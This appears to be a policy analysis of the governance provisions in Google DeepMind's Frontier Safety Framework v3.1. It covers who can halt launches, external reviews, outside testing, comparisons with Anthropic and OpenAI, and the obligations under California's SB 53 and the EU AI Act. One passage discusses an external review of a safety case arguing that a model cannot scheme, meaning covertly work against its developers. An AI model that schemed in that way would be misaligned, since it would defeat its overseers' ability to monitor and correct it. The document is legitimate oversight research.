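The most specific criticism comes from *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review that a member of GovAI's team wrote in a personal capacity after the April 2026 update. The reviewer says the new governance section leaves out which people make which decisions and whether any of them can stop a launch. It also doesn't explain the escalation process or how Google would settle a dispute between its own teams.

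Teams are most likely to disagree about close cases. Suppose Google's cybersecurity specialists think that Heron, the invented model, has reached the CCL for cyberattacks, but the team that built it disagrees. Google mentions escalation procedures in version 3.1 but doesn't specify whether the dispute would go to the RSC, the Launch Review forum or the head of Google DeepMind. It also doesn't specify whether the launch would wait for a decision.

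Seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. The index uses evidence up to 3 June, so it covers version 3.1 of the framework. Google DeepMind received a C overall, a C for its safety framework and a C- for governance and accountability. No company received higher than a C+ overall. The institute wrote that it was unclear which internal body at Google could "halt deployment independently of executive leadership", and recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

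Google's grades have risen. In July 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the company a C- overall, a D+ for its framework and a D for governance. Version 2.0 of the framework, which names the three councils, was in force at the time. Naming them evidently earned Google little credit, although the governance grade also covers matters such as company structure and whistleblowing.

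These grades are opinions, and each reviewer decides how to weigh the evidence. The institute also has a stake in the debate. It organised an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. The institute's finding about decision-makers is easier to trust because anyone can check it against the framework.

The institute's own researchers, who were comparing these policies line by line, had trouble with this question. They wrote that Google had identified no decision-making body, then listed the councils from version 2.0, which Google had replaced nine months before. They also misread that version, numbering "Responsibility" and "Safety Council" as separate bodies although the RSC is a single council.

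### Can employees police their employer?

The RSC's last publicly named co-chairs, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, are both Google executives, and no version of the framework lets anyone outside the company make a decision. Executives may still refuse a launch, since a disaster would hurt Google as well as the public, but they also feel pressure to release. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a laboratory under considerable strain. A reviewer who delays a model in those conditions faces complaints immediately, while the harm the delay prevented may never become visible.

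Conflicts of interest can also affect the evidence reviewers see. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly working against its developers. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging such arguments. They warned that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. Their review raised new concerns that were serious enough to affect the scope of the safety case.

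This single review of one safety case shows that outsiders can find problems that capable authors have missed, though not that Google released anything dangerous. The reviewers could find these problems because Google had published the argument. Google did not publish the CBRN safety case that the RSC reviewed for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so outsiders could not examine it in the same way.

Google uses outside testers. It told the Future of Life Institute that it gave the testers access to Gemini 3.1 Pro without the safety filters relevant to their field, raised their usage limits where necessary, and did not log their prompts or the model's answers. These conditions help testers find dangerous abilities. However, Google wrote its own summary of their findings and had the final say over what appeared in the model card. OpenAI also controls what goes into its reports, but it has let some testers,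 such as the evaluation group METR, publish separately after a review for confidential material.

Testers supply evidence, but Google's staff decide what to do with it. In version 3.1, Google says it will involve outside parties "as needed". The GovAI reviewer objected that Google does not specify when it would involve them, what role they would play or what information they would receive. The council could presumably ask for a second opinion, but the framework does not require it to.

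Google's staff also decide which releases need the fullest scrutiny. In its survey reply, the company said that Gemini 3 Pro was the last "new" flagship model for the framework's purposes. That would explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro received a model card but no full safety report. Google also said that it made "very minor" changes to 3.1 Pro after the final tests and did not mention them in the card. The changes may well have been harmless, but Google's statement is the only evidence outsiders have of that.

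### Has Google promised anything it could break?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, criticised version 1.0 almost as soon as it appeared. Stein-Perlman (2024) noted in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that Google DeepMind often used the word "aim" and never used "commit". The company described its planned tests reasonably well but did not tie any result to a particular safeguard. Stein-Perlman argued that this made the plan too imprecise for Google to commit to, even if it wanted to. Google had also not promised to publish test results or to announce when a model reached a threshold.

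A senior Google DeepMind employee, apparently the safety researcher Rohin Shah, replied in the comments that the company preferred to try the framework before making formal commitments, because the science was young and good practice would change. The company was already testing models for dangerous abilities without an official obligation, the employee said, and had published results for Gemini 1.5. The employee was also glad that Google's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make.

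The reply was a reasonable defence of a first attempt. A company that makes a precise promise too early may test for the wrong thing, or have to break the promise publicly when the science changes. But this defence weakens with each revision, and version 3.1 is the fourth version in two years.

Google has since dealt with several of Stein-Perlman's objections. It now recommends a security level and an approach to reducing risk for each CCL, covers some internal uses of its models, and addresses the risk that a model might work against its developers. Version 1.0 covered only misuse because the company expected danger from misuse to appear first. The objection about outside accountability still stands. Google often reports in model cards that a model has reached an alert threshold, but the framework does not require Google to tell the public.

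Google DeepMind's promises to pause work have become weaker. One reviewer for the 2026 index judged that the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and the institute made similar criticisms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. "Voided" is a little strong for Google, which made no unconditional promise to pause even in version 1.0, but the RSC or any other reviewer now has less text to cite when arguing for a halt.

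In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a different set of promises, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments that it and other companies had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, they argued that Google had violated the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without safety documentation. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

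Both sides had a point. The Seoul pledges call for public transparency about how companies carry out their safety commitments, and Google released the model weeks before publishing a model card. But the pledges set no deadline for model cards and allow companies to withhold sensitive information. They also ask companies to assign roles and responsibilities for safety, which Google says it has done internally.

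Google has since told the Future of Life Institute that version 3.1 is "fully implemented". OpenAI described its framework as still in progress, while Anthropic and Meta each described theirs as "substantially implemented". Google may be ahead of them, but a framework is also easier to complete when it leaves many choices to the company's own judgement. Google's answer covered only the measures required by the policy and "the risks we have detected".

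### The case for leaving the framework flexible

Google had legal, privacy and safety reviews long before it had this framework. Its February 2026 progress report, Google (2026), describes expert reviews before AI launches, checks on whether safeguards are adequate for a wide range of risks, and gradual expansion into new regions and languages. A separate chain of command for extreme risks could duplicate or contradict this work. If the framework doesn't name committees, Google also doesn't have to revise it after each reorganisation.

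Even the GovAI reviewer thought version 3.1 was a meaningful improvement. The new TCLs require action before a risk becomes severe. For misuse risks, Google added security measures, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against disloyal employees and well-resourced attackers. The reviewer also found the five-step risk process easier to follow and welcomed Google's apparent decision to keep a single framework, since Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a second one for regulators.

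These are good reasons for a flexible framework, but they do not explain the most important omissions. Google could leave its committees out of the document and still include rules that would not need rewriting after a reorganisation. For example, the framework could require a launch to wait while reviewers disagree, or bar the leader of the team that built a model from approving its safety case.

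### Has naming a decision-maker constrained Anthropic or OpenAI?

Google's two main American rivals are more open about who decides. The table compares the companies' policies as the Future of Life Institute described them in mid-2026.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on deployment | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves; the chief executive has the final word on whether the risk assessment is adequate | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
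| Who oversees the decision | No board committee named | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision | A board committee, which may reverse it |
| Outside checks on compliance | None described | A roughly yearly review of whether the company followed its procedures | Independent audits of security controls |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its safety policy. Anthropic must also brief a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, on its risk reports, but the institute found it unclear whether the trust or the board could veto a decision. Staff can report breaches of the policy to the officer or to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and they can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

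OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, reviews evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and recommends safeguards. In one documented case of its influence, the group concluded that GPT-5's reasoning version had reached the "High" threshold, so OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards before deploying it. The public therefore knows which body made the judgement and what followed, whereas Google has not named the body that approved Gemini 3 Pro.

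Named bodies do not necessarily make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice, and the institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. Anthropic's officer did not prevent the company from replacing its promise to pause unilaterally with a weaker one that depends partly on what competitors do. A reviewer can insist that a company follow its rules, but this helps little once the company's leaders have changed them.

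Anthropic has one procedural safeguard that would suit Google's framework. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors already pose greater risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Google also allows this argument but does not require anyone more senior to approve its use. A company can easily use the argument to justify a release it already wants, so it makes sense to require a second approval.

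### What the law requires

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's findings as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Some legal duties now exist. In an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks for the risk-management group SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observed that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way to hold companies accountable.

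California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Google easily meets the revenue threshold, and its largest Gemini models almost certainly meet the computing threshold. The company must publish a framework and describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses one extensively internally, as well as the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out these processes. The law does not require Google to name a committee or give one a veto, so a short governance section like the one in version 3.1 may be enough.

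SB 53 also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for Google. The framework's wording also limits what the attorney general could prove. If Google had promised that the RSC would approve every response plan, a single plan without that approval would be a clear breach. Under version 3.1, a court would first have to decide which governance function was "appropriate", and Google makes that choice.

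Other parts of SB 53 may have more practical effect. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, so Google would take a legal risk if it publicly exaggerated its compliance. It also protects employees who work on severe risks from retaliation if they report a violation or a serious danger to the public. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Someone who saw Google skip a review required by the framework could therefore report it, when outsiders would probably never find out otherwise.

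The European Union's rules on internal governance are more detailed. In 2025 Google signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Signatories agree to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its risks are acceptable. They must "clearly define, assign and document" responsibility for severe risks at every level of the company. Someone in senior management must monitor these risks, a committee or independent body must oversee the work, and another person, such as the head of internal audit, must check that the process is adequate.

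The governance section of version 3.1 closely follows the Code's language on allocating responsibilities, but the institute found no executive risk officer, audit function or board committee in the document. Google may still be complying with the Code, because a signatory can record these roles in internal files, which it must keep for at least ten years and show to the EU's AI Office on request.

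The AI Act binds Google whether or not it follows the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating models and restricting their sale. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3% would be more than $10 billion.

Neither California nor the EU requires a yearly outside audit of whether Google has followed its framework. The Code mentions external auditors only "where appropriate". Illinois's SB 315 would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. For now, the AI Office can find out more than the public about what the RSC does, because it can ask Google for records of who made important decisions about risk and why.
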